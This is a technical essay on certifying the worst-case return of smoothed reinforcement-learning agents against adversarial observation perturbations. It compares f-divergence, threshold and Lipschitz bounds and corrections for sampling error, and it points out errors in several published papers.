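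The earlier CartPole agent scores 200 in 90% of clean episodes and 0 in the rest. Under total variation with $B=0.5\sigma$, the first round should find ν = 200 and η = 100. If the returns in the second round average 180, the bound before the correction is 140.5. The range of returns is 200, which gives a margin of 3.0, and subtracting it leaves a certified return of 137.5. Halving the margin would take 40,000 episodes.

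Mu and colleagues use log(2/κ) instead of log(1/κ), which protects against errors in both directions and raises the margin to 3.3. A certificate only needs protection against a bound that is too high, since one that is too low is still valid.

Their statement of the inequality misprints the probability that the estimate lies within the margin as at most 1 − κ, when it should be at least 1 − κ. Read literally, the misprinted version would mean that the estimate falls outside the margin at least 1% of the time. Their formula for the margin is correct.

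The 99% confidence applies to the whole procedure, so if many teams each certified an agent this way, on average at most 1% of them would report a return above the true worst case. The sampled episodes must be independent and come from the same task and smoothed policy that the certificate is meant to cover. If they come from a simulator, the certificate applies only to that simulator.

### A poor solver makes the certificate weaker, not false

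The dual variables could even come from another agent's returns or from a guess. If the first round chose ν = 150 and η = 75 for the example agent, the certified return would be 103.1 instead of 137.5, which is a weaker guarantee but still a valid one.

The two rounds have to use different episodes. A solver picks the pair that looks best on its episodes, so the bound calculated on those episodes is too high on average. The error can be large when failures are rare. Suppose an agent scores 200 in 99.9% of clean episodes and 0 in the rest. A sample of 1,000 episodes then has a 37% chance of containing no failures. In that case every return in the sample would be 200, and the KL program would certify 200 at any budget, although at $B=\sigma$ the true minimum over the ball is 174.5.

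With a fresh second sample, this mistake makes the bound too loose to be useful, but still valid. On a sample without failures, the solver pushes ν towards zero, which makes $h$ enormous for a return of 0. A failure in the second sample then pulls the bound far below zero. If there is none, the margin has the same effect, because $R$ must allow for a return of 0. To avoid wasting the run, we can add one imaginary failure to the first sample before solving. The guarantee still holds because the proof doesn't restrict how we choose the pair.

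The printed algorithm has a second misprint, which affects the solver. Step 2 sums the values of $f^*$ over the 1,000 episodes without dividing by 1,000. For KL divergence, this is equivalent to adding log 1,000, or about 6.9, to the radius. The example agent would already fail every time at a radius of 2.3, so the solver would choose a pair that certifies nothing. The certificates that Mu and colleagues plot are well above zero, so their experiments presumably used the average.

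### Which solver to use

For most of their programs, Mu and colleagues cite CVXPY, a Python tool that accepts convex problems in near-mathematical notation and passes them to a suitable solver. The total variation and hockey-stick programs are linear programs because their conjugates are piecewise linear, and they hardly need a solver. For total variation, sorting the returns is enough to find the best cut-off $t$.

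Mu and colleagues use a general optimiser from SciPy, a scientific library for Python, for the Rényi program. If the optimiser stops at a poor pair, the second round still gives a valid bound.

Solvers meet constraints only to within a small tolerance, which can invalidate the guarantee. A pair that slightly breaks a constraint is inadmissible and its $f^*$ is infinite at some possible return, but code that uses only the formula for the admissible region will still output a finite number. The safe course is to check the constraint after solving and lower η if necessary.

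### The lowest possible return must be known in advance

For total variation, η can be at most $J_{\min}+\nu/2$, and for hockey-stick divergence at most $J_{\min}+\nu$. The proof requires $J_{\min}$ to be the lowest possible return. Mu and colleagues write the first limit with a minimum over $J(\tau)$ and the second with $J(\tau)$ alone. They don't specify in either theorem whether τ covers all possible episodes or only the sampled ones.

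Using the lowest sampled return can produce a false certificate. Suppose an agent scores 150 or 200 about equally often, but drops the pole immediately once in 100,000 episodes. There is a 90% chance that 11,000 episodes contain no such failure. With a sample minimum of 150 and ρ = 0.197, the total variation program gives

$$175-0.197\times(200-150)\approx165 .$$

With the true minimum of 0, it gives about 135.5. The first figure is about 30 points too high, and correcting for sampling error in the average does not fix this. Under the hockey-stick divergence with γ = 2, where ρ is 0.026, the same mistake adds about 4 points.

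More episodes don't solve the problem for total variation. A limit of 0.197 allows an attack to raise an event's probability from one in a billion to almost 20%, so even an extremely rare failure can have a large effect on the bound. Limits on KL or chi-square divergence restrict such increases much more tightly. After 10,000 episodes without a failure, we can be 99% confident that the clean probability of failure is below 0.046%. The table shows how far an attacker with $B=0.5\sigma$ could raise that probability under each divergence.

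| Divergence | Highest probability of failure under attack |
|---|---|
| Total variation | 19.8% |
| KL | 3.7% |
| Hockey-stick, γ = 2 | 2.7% |
| Chi-square | 1.2% |

With Rényi divergence, η has no upper limit for orders above 1, but it can't exceed the lowest possible return for orders below 1.

The remedy is to take $J_{\min}$ from the rules of the task, which in CartPole give 0. In tasks where rewards can be negative, the lowest reward per step times the longest possible episode length is a safe lower bound. A bound far below the true minimum keeps the certificate valid but weakens it. If the true minimum is 0 but the defender can rule out only returns below −200, the total variation certificate at this budget falls by another 39 points.

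If returns have no lower limit, neither total variation nor hockey-stick divergence gives a certificate. We can't create a limit by counting every return below 0 as 0, because that would hide the worst losses. Capping high returns is safe, since counting a return of 500 as 200 can only lower the bound.

### The correction depends on the divergence

Applying Hoeffding's inequality also requires the lowest and highest possible returns, because they determine $R$, which Mu and colleagues correctly define as the range of the function being averaged. This is not generally the range of the return. Using the smallest and largest values in the sample would again leave out unseen failures.

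The next table gives the margins for the example agent at $B=0.5\sigma$, assuming that the first round found the best pair and that exactly 90% of the 10,000 new episodes scored 200.

| Divergence | Before correction | Margin | Certified return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 140.5 | 3.0 | 137.5 |
| KL | 144.4 | 4.8 | 139.6 |
| Chi-square | 148.0 | 5.2 | 142.8 |
| Hockey-stick, γ = 2 | 154.8 | 6.1 | 148.7 |

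The hockey-stick margin is proportional to γ, because the program multiplies every shortfall by γ.

With KL divergence, $h$ can have a far larger range because it is an exponential. For the agent that fails in 0.1% of episodes, the worst case at $B=\sigma$ makes failures 127 times as likely, and $h$ has a range of about 5,080. The Hoeffding margin is then 77 points, which lowers the certified return from 174.5 to 97.4.

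We can avoid part of that loss. For a given ν, the same upper bound on the average of $e^{-J/\nu}$ applies to every value of η, so we can choose η again after applying the correction. Doing so with the same ν raises the certificate to 131.5.

### Tighter corrections

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest possible spread of samples within their range. Most agents' returns vary less than that, and other corrections make use of this smaller spread.

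An empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance, $\hat v$. One standard version has the margin

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat v\log(2/\kappa)}{n}}+\frac{7R\log(2/\kappa)}{3(n-1)} .$$

The range still appears, but divided by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$, so it matters much less in a large sample. For the total variation certificate of the example agent, the margin falls from 3.0 to 2.2. For a steady agent that scores 160 or 200 with equal probability, it falls to 0.9. The work that Mu and colleagues cite for Hoeffding's inequality, *Empirical Bernstein Boosting*, is named after this better bound.

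Betting-based intervals also adapt to the data. To test whether the true mean return could be as low as 175, we suppose that a gambler starts with £1 and bets before every episode that the return will be above 175. The terms of the bets ensure that the gambler's expected wealth can't grow if the true mean is 175 or less. The chance of ever reaching £100 is then at most 1%, so if the gambler does reach it, we can rule out 175. The certified mean is the lowest value that we can't rule out. For the example agent, a bet size chosen from the first round gives a margin of about 1.9 points under total variation. The bound also holds throughout sampling, so we can stop as soon as the certificate is good enough, whereas Hoeffding's inequality requires us to fix the number of episodes in advance.

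A confidence band covers the whole distribution of returns instead of one average. With 10,000 episodes, we can be 99% confident that, at all return levels simultaneously, the true probability of a return at or below that level exceeds the observed fraction by at most 0.0152. We can therefore move 1.52% of the probability from the best returns to the lowest possible return and solve the program for this more pessimistic distribution. The result is valid because lowering some clean returns cannot raise the minimum over the ball.

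For the example agent, the band raises the probability of failure from 10% to 11.5%. The resulting certificates match those in the last table to within about 0.1 points. For the agent with rare failures, the band does much better than Hoeffding's inequality with a fixed pair. The table compares the corrections for that agent under KL divergence at $B=\sigma$, assuming 10 failures in 10,000 episodes.

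| Correction | Certified return |
|---|---|
| None (true distribution known) | 174.5 |
| Exact binomial limit on the failure rate | 170.5 |
| Empirical Bernstein, fixed pair | 163.0 |
| Confidence band | 148.7 |
| Hoeffding, fixed pair | 97.4 |

The binomial limit works best here because this agent has only two possible returns. With 10 failures in 10,000 episodes, it bounds the failure rate at 0.20% with 99% confidence. Empirical Bernstein is a good general choice for agents with many possible returns. The band is less precise about rare failures because it allows the same error of 0.0152 across the whole distribution, including the lowest returns.

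Kumar and colleagues' certificate for the average return also starts from the observed distribution, using a method from *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020). In that paper's experiments with image classifiers, using the distribution of confidence scores gave better guarantees than a simpler method.

Hockey-stick divergence allows another approach because its certificate depends on the average return of the lowest-scoring fraction of clean episodes, known in finance as conditional value at risk. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024) bound this average from simulated runs of a policy, without assuming a shape for the distribution. Their method also bounds the expected value, the value at risk (a quantile) and the probability of failure.

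### Choosing the divergence after seeing the results

Mu and colleagues tune the hockey-stick factor γ and the Rényi order to get the best certificate, but they don't say in their account of the experiments which episodes they used. Tuning on the first 1,000 episodes would not affect the guarantee, but tuning on the 10,000 certifying episodes would weaken it, because the highest of several estimated bounds is more likely than the others to be an overestimate.

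If someone calculates 20 certificates from the same episodes, each at 99% confidence, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 20%. Reporting only the best one doesn't reduce that risk. Dividing the permitted error among the 20 certificates restores the guarantee but widens the margin modestly, from 6.1 to 7.8 points for the example agent at γ = 2. A curve of certificates at 20 budgets needs the same adjustment if the whole curve is to hold with 99% confidence.

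A confidence band makes all of this unnecessary. If the band holds, so does every certificate calculated from it, for any divergence, parameter or budget. We don't even need the first round of episodes, because we can solve for η and ν directly on the pessimistic distribution.

Using the wrong σ can undo all these precautions. The radius depends on $B/\sigma$, so σ must be the actual standard deviation of the noise, in the same units as the budget. In the instructions that Mu and colleagues published with their code, a CartPole training command sets "sigma" to 0.1, with a note that the standard deviation is 0.2. A Freeway attack command uses noise of 2.55 and a budget of 102, which would be 0.01 and 0.4 if pixel values ran from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255. If the true standard deviation is 0.2 and someone enters 0.4, a budget of 0.1 is treated as $0.25\sigma$ instead of $0.5\sigma$. The chi-square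 program would then give the example agent 164.8 instead of 148.0, before any correction for sampling.

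## Can an f-divergence certificate match the best possible one?

A certificate based on a single f-divergence can match the best possible one for some agents. With Gaussian noise and an ℓ2 budget for the whole episode, the best certificate that uses only the clean distribution of returns has a simple formula. Kumar and colleagues obtain it by bounding the probability of reaching each return separately and adding the results. The derivation by Mu and colleagues, who claim that their bound is at least as tight, contains an error.

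### One bound for each threshold

In CartPole, the average return is the probability of lasting at least 1 step, plus the probability of lasting at least 2, and so on up to 200. The adaptive Neyman-Pearson lemma limits how far an attack can lower each of these probabilities. For returns between $a$ and $b$, adding up the limits gives

$$\mathbb E_q[J]=a+\int_a^b P_q(J\ge t)\,dt\ \ge\ a+\int_a^b \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(P_p(J\ge t)\big)-\frac B\sigma\Big)\,dt .$$

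We call the right side the threshold bound. The earlier example agent scores 200 in 90% of clean episodes and 0 in the rest, so it reaches every threshold from 1 to 200 with probability 0.9. An attack can lower this probability to 0.783 at $B=0.5\sigma$, which gives a certified return of 156.6, and to 0.611 at $B=\sigma$, which gives 122.2. The best results from total variation, KL and chi-square divergence were lower, at 148.0 and 103.4.

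*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, the source of this method, describes a simpler bound that uses only a classifier's mean confidence score. Suppose a classifier gives its chosen label a score of 0.55 on every noisy copy of an image. The noise can produce any input, so the score is 0.55 everywhere and no perturbation can change the average. The simpler bound must also hold for a classifier with the same mean that scores 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the rest, so it guarantees an average above 0.5 only for perturbations up to $0.126\sigma$.

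The same is true of returns. An agent that scores 160 or 200 with equal probability has a mean of 180, like the example agent. At $B=0.5\sigma$, a bound that uses only the mean and the range certifies 156.6 for both agents. The threshold bound certifies 172.3 for the steadier agent, because its probability of scoring at least 160 remains 1 under attack.

### Why no higher bound is possible

To show that the threshold bound is the best possible, we need a task with the same clean distribution of returns in which an attack lowers the average return to exactly that bound. Kumar and colleagues construct such a task for a single threshold. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* has a worst-case classifier whose score falls in steps, which covers many thresholds. Combining the two ideas proves that the bound on returns is the best possible.

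Take a task with a single step, and let $Z$ be the noise in the first coordinate of the reading, in units of σ. Without an attack, $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The policy chooses its action by looking only at this coordinate, and higher values lead to actions with lower rewards. We set the cut-offs so that the return is at least $t$ exactly when

$$Z\le\Phi^{-1}\big(P_p(J\ge t)\big).$$

The clean probability of reaching $t$ is then $P_p(J\ge t)$ for every $t$, as required. An attacker who adds $B$ to the coordinate raises $Z$ by $B/\sigma$, which lowers the probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(P_p(J\ge t))-B/\sigma)$. The same attack therefore reaches the limit at every threshold, so the average return equals the threshold bound.

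Take the earlier agent that scores 0 in 5% of clean episodes, 100 in 15% and 200 in 80%. In the constructed task, the policy earns 200 when $Z$ is below 0.84, 100 when it is between 0.84 and 1.64, and 0 when it is above 1.64. At $B=\sigma$ the attack lowers the probability of scoring at least 100 from 0.95 to 0.740 and the probability of scoring 200 from 0.8 to 0.437, so the average score falls to 117.8.

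Someone who sees only the clean returns can't tell whether they came from this task or from a real game of CartPole. Any certificate based on those returns alone must hold for both, so it can't exceed 117.8. The same is true if the thresholds are very fine or the returns vary continuously.

### A single divergence can match the bound but not beat it

An f-divergence certificate depends only on the clean distribution of returns and the radius of the ball, which are the same in the constructed task as in the real one. In the constructed task, the divergence between clean and attacked episodes is exactly the closed-form value for a Gaussian shift of $B$, so the attacked distribution lies inside the ball. The certificate is the lowest average return in the ball, so it can't be higher than the average return of any distribution the ball contains. It is therefore at most the threshold bound, for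 every choice of $f$. Using several divergences together doesn't change this, because the attacked distribution lies in all of their balls.

The table compares the certificates for three agents. The second agent's returns are spread evenly between 0 and 200. The certificates for hockey-stick divergence use the factor γ that gives the highest certified return.

| Agent and budget | Total variation | KL | Chi-square | Best hockey-stick | Threshold bound |
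|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 or 0, $B=0.5\sigma$ | 140.5 | 144.4 | 148.0 | 156.6 | 156.6 |
| Evenly spread, $B=0.5\sigma$ | 64.4 | 71.5 | 69.2 | 64.4 | 72.4 |
| 200, 100 or 0, $B=\sigma$ | 98.4 | 107.3 | 104.7 | 112.0 | 117.8 |

A certificate matches the threshold bound when the worst case in its ball reweights the returns as the Gaussian shift does. In the constructed task, the shift multiplies each outcome's probability by an exponential function of $Z$, while the worst case for KL divergence multiplies it by an exponential function of the return. The two agree if the return is a linear function of $Z$, so that the clean returns are normally distributed. If their mean is μ and their standard deviation is $s$, the KL certificate and the threshold bound both equal $\mu-sB/\sigma$. Evenly spread returns are close enough to normal that the KL certificate falls less than one point below the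 threshold bound.

The hockey-stick divergence gives the best possible certificate for agents with only two possible returns. For the agent with evenly spread returns, the best factor is γ = 1, where the divergence equals total variation, and the certificate is 8 points below the best possible one.

### The whole hockey-stick family recovers the optimum

A hockey-stick limit of $\rho_\gamma$ means that no event with clean probability $p(A)$ can have an attacked probability above $\rho_\gamma+\gamma\,p(A)$. If $A$ is the event that the return stays below $t$, we get

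$$P_q(J\ge t)\ \ge\ 1-\rho_\gamma-\gamma\,\big(1-P_p(J\ge t)\big).$$

The best factor is the likelihood ratio at the cut-off in the constructed task:

$$\gamma_t=\exp\left(\frac B\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(P_p(J\ge t)\big)-\frac{B^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

With this factor, the inequality gives the Neyman-Pearson bound exactly. For the example agent at $B=0.5\sigma$, the factor is 1.67 and the radius is 0.050. The probability of scoring 200 is at least $1-0.050-0.167=0.783$, so the certified return is 156.6. At $B=\sigma$, the factor is 2.18, the radius is 0.171 and the certified return is 122.2. γ doesn't have to be chosen precisely, since γ = 2 certifies 154.8 at $B=0.5\sigma$ and 121.9 at $B=\sigma$.

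Each threshold has its own best factor, so we need one hockey-stick limit for an agent with two possible returns and two limits for an agent with three. For the agent that scores 200, 100 or 0, the best factors at $B=\sigma$ are 3.14 for the threshold of 100 and 1.41 for the threshold of 200. Imposing both limits in one program certifies 117.8, compared with 112.0 for the best single factor. If the returns vary continuously, we may need the whole family of hockey-stick limits, and using the threshold formula directly is then easier.

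A threshold needs a factor γ below 1 when the clean probability of reaching it is below $\Phi(B/2\sigma)$. For these factors, we subtract $1-\gamma$ from $\max(u-\gamma,0)$ to keep $f(1)=0$. Rose and Oprea show that the result is γ times the hockey-stick divergence with factor $1/\gamma$ and the two distributions swapped. For an agent that scores 200 in half its episodes and 0 in the rest, the factor needed at $B=0.5\sigma$ is γ = 0.88. This certifies a return of 61.7, while a solver limited to factors of 1 or more certifies 60.5.

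Dvijotham and colleagues proved a similar result for classifiers, and Rose and Oprea restate it. If we know only a lower bound on the probability of the top label and an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up, two well-chosen hockey-stick limits give the best possible certificate. The theorem holds for any kind of noise, as long as each radius is the exact worst-case divergence. Most other single divergences do not give the best certificate.

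### The opposite claim in ReCePS

Mu and colleagues describe Kumar and colleagues' method as a special case of their program and conclude that optimising the full program gives equal or tighter bounds. The derivation starts from an objective for the threshold method, in which the convex conjugate $f^*$ appears once for each threshold. Each term has weight $H(g_i)=P(J\ge g_i)$, the clean probability of reaching $g_i$. The lowest possible return, $a$, has weight $H(a)$.

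The next step uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex function and weights that sum to 1, the weighted average of the function is at least the function of the weighted average. To simplify the result, the derivation replaces

$$H(a)+\sum_i H(g_i)$$

with 1. But these are tail probabilities, and they overlap. An episode that scores 200 also scores at least 100, so it counts towards both thresholds. $H(a)$ alone is already 1, because every episode earns at least the lowest possible return. For the example agent with a single threshold at 200, the sum is $1+0.9=1.9$.

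The weights that do sum to 1 are the probabilities of the bands between thresholds, $H(g_i)-H(g_{i+1})$. The argument still fails with these weights, because Jensen's inequality would give $f^*$ of the average return, whereas the program needs the average of $f^*$ over the individual returns. The last line of the derivation treats these as equal. An agent that always earned its average return would lose nothing under attack, so the corrected step shows only that the certified return of the example agent is at most 180.

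The derivation's starting point is also a problem, because its objective uses the conjugate of one hockey-stick divergence throughout. Kumar and colleagues apply the exact Gaussian formula at each threshold, which amounts to choosing a new hockey-stick factor each time. A correct version of the argument would compare Mu and colleagues' program with the same program after every return is rounded down to the nearest threshold. Rounding down can't raise the certificate, but this doesn't imply anything about the threshold bound.

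A bound from a single divergence is equal to or looser than the threshold method's bound. The two are equal when the agent has only two possible returns. For the agent with three possible returns, at $B=\sigma$, the threshold method certifies a return of 117.8 using only the thresholds 100 and 200. The program for $\ell_2$ attacks in ReCePS, which uses one hockey-stick divergence with a tuned factor, certifies at most 112.0.

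### How ReCePS could still do better in practice

The ordering above assumes that we know the clean distribution exactly and use every threshold. With few thresholds, the threshold method loses a lot through rounding. For the evenly spread agent at $B=0.5\sigma$, using thresholds at 50, 100 and 150 gives a certificate of 49.9, compared with 64.4 from a single hockey-stick divergence. Placing thresholds every 10 points raises the certificate to 67.5, and using every threshold gives 72.4. Adding thresholds takes little extra work, because we can use every distinct return in the sample as a threshold without running more episodes.

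The correction for sampling error can matter more. For the earlier agent that fails in 0.1% of episodes, suppose 10 of 10,000 sampled episodes fail. At $B=\sigma$ the best hockey-stick factor is 13.3, and without a correction both methods would certify 196.3. The next table shows the certified returns at 99% confidence.

| Method | Correction | Certified return |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Exact binomial | 193.9 |
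| One hockey-stick, γ = 13.3 | Empirical Bernstein | 190.3 |
| Thresholds | Confidence band | 174.6 |
| One hockey-stick, γ = 13.3 | Hoeffding | 155.9 |

A hockey-stick certificate with an empirical Bernstein correction beats the threshold method with a confidence band by almost 16 points, although neither is better before correction. The band does badly here because it allows for a failure rate of 1.6% instead of 0.1%, and a Gaussian attack can make a rare failure much more likely.

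For CartPole, Kumar and colleagues compared the confidence band with a separate Clopper-Pearson (exact binomial) limit for each of the 200 steps. To keep 95% confidence overall, they allowed each separate limit an error probability of only 0.025%. The separate limits still gave slightly better certificates than the band.

If a single-divergence certificate comes out above the threshold bound, we should therefore look for the reason in the thresholds or the sampling, because a better choice of $f$ can't explain it. The two methods may have used different episodes or different corrections. The certificate may also be invalid, for example if someone took the lowest sampled return as the lowest possible one.

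### The Lipschitz bound

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify the average return by limiting how quickly it can change. They join the perturbations from all the steps of an episode into one long vector and treat the average return of the smoothed policy as a function of that vector. The function is Lipschitz continuous, which means that there is a limit $L$ on how much it can change per unit of perturbation. Their value is

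$$L=\frac{b-a}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac2\pi}.$$

An attacker who can use a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps has a total perturbation length of at most $\varepsilon\sqrt H$, which takes the place of $B$. The certified return is the clean average minus $L\varepsilon\sqrt H$. For the example agent, this gives 100.2 at $B=0.5\sigma$ and 20.4 at $B=\sigma$.

Wu and colleagues say that the bound is usually loose and attribute this to the values of $a$ and $b$, which they take from the task specification. In the example, the bound is still 56 points too low at $B=0.5\sigma$, even though these values are exact.

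One reason is that the constant is twice as large as it needs to be. Let $F$ be the return as a function of the noise, and let $Z$ be the noise in the direction of the attack, in units of σ. The slope of the average return in that direction is $\mathbb E[FZ]/\sigma$. Since $Z$ averages zero, subtracting a constant from $F$ leaves the slope unchanged. We subtract the midpoint of the range, so that what remains is never larger than $(b-a)/2$ in either direction. The average size of $Z$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, which gives

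$$|\text{slope}|\ \le\ \frac{b-a}{2\sigma}\sqrt{\frac2\pi}=\frac{b-a}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} .$$

No smaller constant works for every agent, because a return that jumps from $a$ to $b$ at $Z=0$ has exactly this slope. With the sharp constant, the certificates for the example agent rise to 140.1 and 100.2.

The other reason is that a Lipschitz bound uses the steepest possible slope for the whole length of the perturbation, but the average return of a smoothed policy can't keep falling that fast. The total variation bound accounts for this and subtracts at most $(b-a)(2\Phi(B/2\sigma)-1)$, which is always less than the sharp Lipschitz loss. The table lists the certificates for the example agent.

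| Certificate | $B=0.5\sigma$ | $B=\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, constant from *CROP* | 100.2 | 20.4 |
| Lipschitz, sharp constant | 140.1 | 100.2 |
| Total variation | 140.5 | 103.4 |
| KL | 144.4 | 101.0 |
| Chi-square | 148.0 | 101.4 |
| Hockey-stick, γ = 2 | 154.8 | 121.9 |
| Threshold bound | 156.6 | 122.2 |

Part of this order holds for every agent. The threshold bound is always the highest, and the total variation bound is higher than the sharp Lipschitz bound, which is higher than the one in *CROP*.

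A Lipschitz argument can avoid the second problem by measuring the average return on a different scale. If $m$ is the average return as a fraction of its range, then $\Phi^{-1}(m)$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of perturbation. This gives the best bound that uses only the mean and the range, which is 156.6 for the example agent at $B=0.5\sigma$. Rose and Oprea credit Salman and colleagues (2019) with deriving the tight certificate for classifiers from a nonlinear Lipschitz property of this kind.

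*CROP*'s second certificate, which bounds percentiles of the return, can also be used to derive a better bound on the mean. For example, the median return under an attack with $B=0.5\sigma$ is at least the clean return at the 31st percentile, since $\Phi(-0.5)=0.309$. If we apply this rule to every percentile and average the results, we get the threshold bound. Wu and colleagues recommend the percentile certificate over the one for the mean because it is much tighter in their experiments, but the median doesn't measure the average return. For the example agent, the certified median is 200, although more than a fifth of the attacked episodes could score 0.

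The proof in *CROP* treats the perturbations as a fixed vector, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adapts during the episode. The certified return still holds against such an attacker because it is lower than the threshold bound, which covers adaptive attackers.

### Where f-divergences keep an advantage

The threshold bound is the best possible only if the clean returns and the total budget are all we know. With the chain rule for KL divergence, we can also account for CartPole episodes that end early. With a limit of $0.1\sigma$ on each of the 200 readings, the threshold bound for the example agent is 89.4. If $x$ is the probability of scoring 200 under attack, the average number of steps is about $200x$ and the KL divergence is at most about $0.005\times200x=x$. The lowest $x$ that satisfies this KL bound is about 0.50, which certifies a return of about 100. If we ignored episode length,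 the KL certificate would be only 62.

f-divergences also make it easier to combine different kinds of randomness. Suppose the example agent has noisy readings and also swaps its push with probability 0.3, and an attacker can both perturb the readings by $B=0.5\sigma$ and replace one action. At order 2, the Rényi divergences are 0.25 for the readings and 0.57 for the action. Adding them and converting the sum to chi-square divergence gives a radius of 1.26 and a certified return of 112.6. The Neyman-Pearson calculation for the combined attack gives 126.1, but we first have to work out the likelihood ratio for every combination of noise and swap. With more changes and more kinds of noise, that calculation becomes longer, while the Rényi calculation remains a sum.

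For some kinds of noise, such as Laplace noise with an ℓ1 budget, nobody has proved a threshold formula against adaptive attackers. The chi-square bound for Laplace noise does hold against them, and certifies 140.5 for an agent with the same returns at $B=0.5\sigma$. This is useful if the policy already has Laplace noise, but it isn't a reason to choose Laplace noise, because with Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation, the threshold bound certifies 156.6 against the same attacker.

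The advantage is clearest for mixtures, where the defence first makes a random choice and then adds noise that depends on it, as Rose and Oprea do with training data. Drawing 100 examples with replacement from MNIST's 60,000 training images gives about $10^{478}$ possible sequences. The noisy training set's distribution has one mixture component for each sequence, so calculating its density at even one point is impractical. Applying the Neyman-Pearson lemma requires the ratio of two such densities. Earlier work handled simple cases by hand, and each new combination of noise and attacker required a new derivation.

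Rose and Oprea avoid this calculation by using divergences, which they only need to average over 101 cases, one for each possible number of poisoned examples in the draw. This average may overstate the true divergence because it ignores overlap between components that don't match. But their method gives the same results as earlier work in the special cases where that work had found exact certificates. One of these is BagFlip (2022), a defence that draws random examples and randomly changes their pixels and labels.

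A reinforcement-learning agent could also use a mixture, for example by choosing its noise level at random before each episode. Suppose the same attack then has size $0.5\sigma$ half the time and $\sigma$ the other half. The hockey-stick divergences with γ = 1.86 are 0.035 and 0.208, and their average of 0.121 certifies a return of 138.6 for the example agent. This bound holds even if the attacker learns which noise level the agent chose. With only two levels, we could also calculate a threshold bound for each and average them, which gives 139.4 if the agent performs equally well at both. That approach needs enough sampled episodes at every noise level, so it is impractical when the random choice has thousands of possible outcomes.

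## What can be certified from a bound at each state?

The certificates so far treat an episode as a single random draw, which suits an attacker with one budget for the whole episode. They weaken as the episode gets longer if the attacker has a fresh budget at every step. The alternative is to bound the shift of the action distribution at each state, then use the rules of the task to work out how much the resulting mistakes can reduce the return.

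### A linear bound on the loss of value

The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the expected return from that state. With a discount factor γ (unrelated to the hockey-stick factor), a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. If no reward exceeds 1, no value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at γ = 0.99.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, study an attacker who can replace the reading at each state $s$ with any reading $\hat s$ from a permitted set $U(s)$. They call this problem a state-adversarial Markov decision process. Their theorem limits the loss of value at every state:

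$$V(s)-V_{\text{attacked}}(s)\ \le\ \alpha\,\max_{s'}\max_{\hat s\in U(s')}\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s'),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),\qquad \alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. At γ = 0.99 and $R_{\max}=1$, the constant α is 19,802. Since the value is at most 100, the bound guarantees nothing unless the total variation stays below about 0.5% at every state. With Gaussian observation noise, the noise would have to be about 79 times as large as the perturbation.

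A direct derivation gives a slightly different constant. If an attack shifts the action distribution by a total variation of τ, the expected value falls by at most τ times the gap between the best and worst actions. That gap is at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The attacker can repeat the shift at every step, and the discount factors sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the total loss is at most $2R_{\max}\tau/(1-\gamma)^2$. At γ = 0.99, this bound is $20{,}000\,R_{\max}\tau$.

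The printed constant is therefore about 1% too small when rewards can have either sign. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it takes a wrong action, and −1 per step from then on. If an attack raises the probability of a wrong action from zero to 0.005% per step, the agent loses 0.995 of value, but the printed theorem allows a loss of only 0.990. The proof seems to have dropped a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from one term of an inequality taken from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). The error hardly matters in practice. When rewards are never negative, the gap between actions is half as large, so the correct constant is 10,000 and the printed one is valid but larger than necessary. Even with 10,000, a shift of 1% per step makes the bound useless.

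### A training penalty from the theorem

Zhang and colleagues use the theorem mainly to justify a training penalty. If a smaller shift in the action distribution limits the damage, training should discourage large shifts. Total variation is hard to compute for most policies, so they use Pinsker's inequality and penalise KL divergence instead. For a Gaussian policy with mean $m(s)$ and a fixed covariance matrix Σ, the penalty is

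$$\frac12\sum_s\ \max_{\hat s\in U(s)}\big(m(\hat s)-m(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(m(\hat s)-m(s)\big).$$

The training algorithm adds a penalty to its usual objective. The penalty is a multiple of the sum, over the states that the agent visits in training, of the largest KL divergence that the attacker can cause at each state. It uses a sum because a sum is easier to optimise than the maximum over all states that the theorem requires.

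Ordinary gradient steps that start at the true reading can't find the worst reading $\hat s$, because the penalty has zero slope there. Zhang and colleagues either add noise to the gradient steps or use network verification to compute an upper limit on the shift.

A deterministic policy needs a different penalty, because the total variation between two different actions is always 1. For continuous actions, Zhang and colleagues imagine adding Gaussian noise to the action, which makes total variation roughly proportional to the distance between the two actions, and they penalise that distance. (Their formula gives twice the usual total variation, but this makes no difference because they tune the penalty's weight.) For Q-learning agents, which choose the action with the highest estimated value, they penalise the agent if, at any permitted reading, another action's estimated value comes close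 to exceeding that of the original choice.

None of the following returns is certified, but the penalty worked well on Humanoid, a simulated walking robot whose state has 376 numbers. An agent with standard training averaged 5,271 without an attack and 884 under the strongest of five attacks. With the penalty, the averages were 6,624 and 6,074. An agent trained instead on attacked observations in half the steps averaged only 234, even without an attack. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the penalty raised the return under attack from 733 to 1,403, still well below the 3,523 that the same agent earned without an attack.

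### Following the loss through the Bellman equation

The linear bound is loose because it charges the attacker's full damage at every step, even after the agent has already failed. A recursion over states avoids this. Without an attack, the value satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the average of its action values:

$$V(s)=\sum_a\bar\pi(a\mid s)\,Q_V(s,a),\qquad Q_V(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

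Here $\bar\pi$ is the randomised policy and $P$ gives the transition probabilities. To obtain a certificate, we replace the average with the worst average over a divergence ball:

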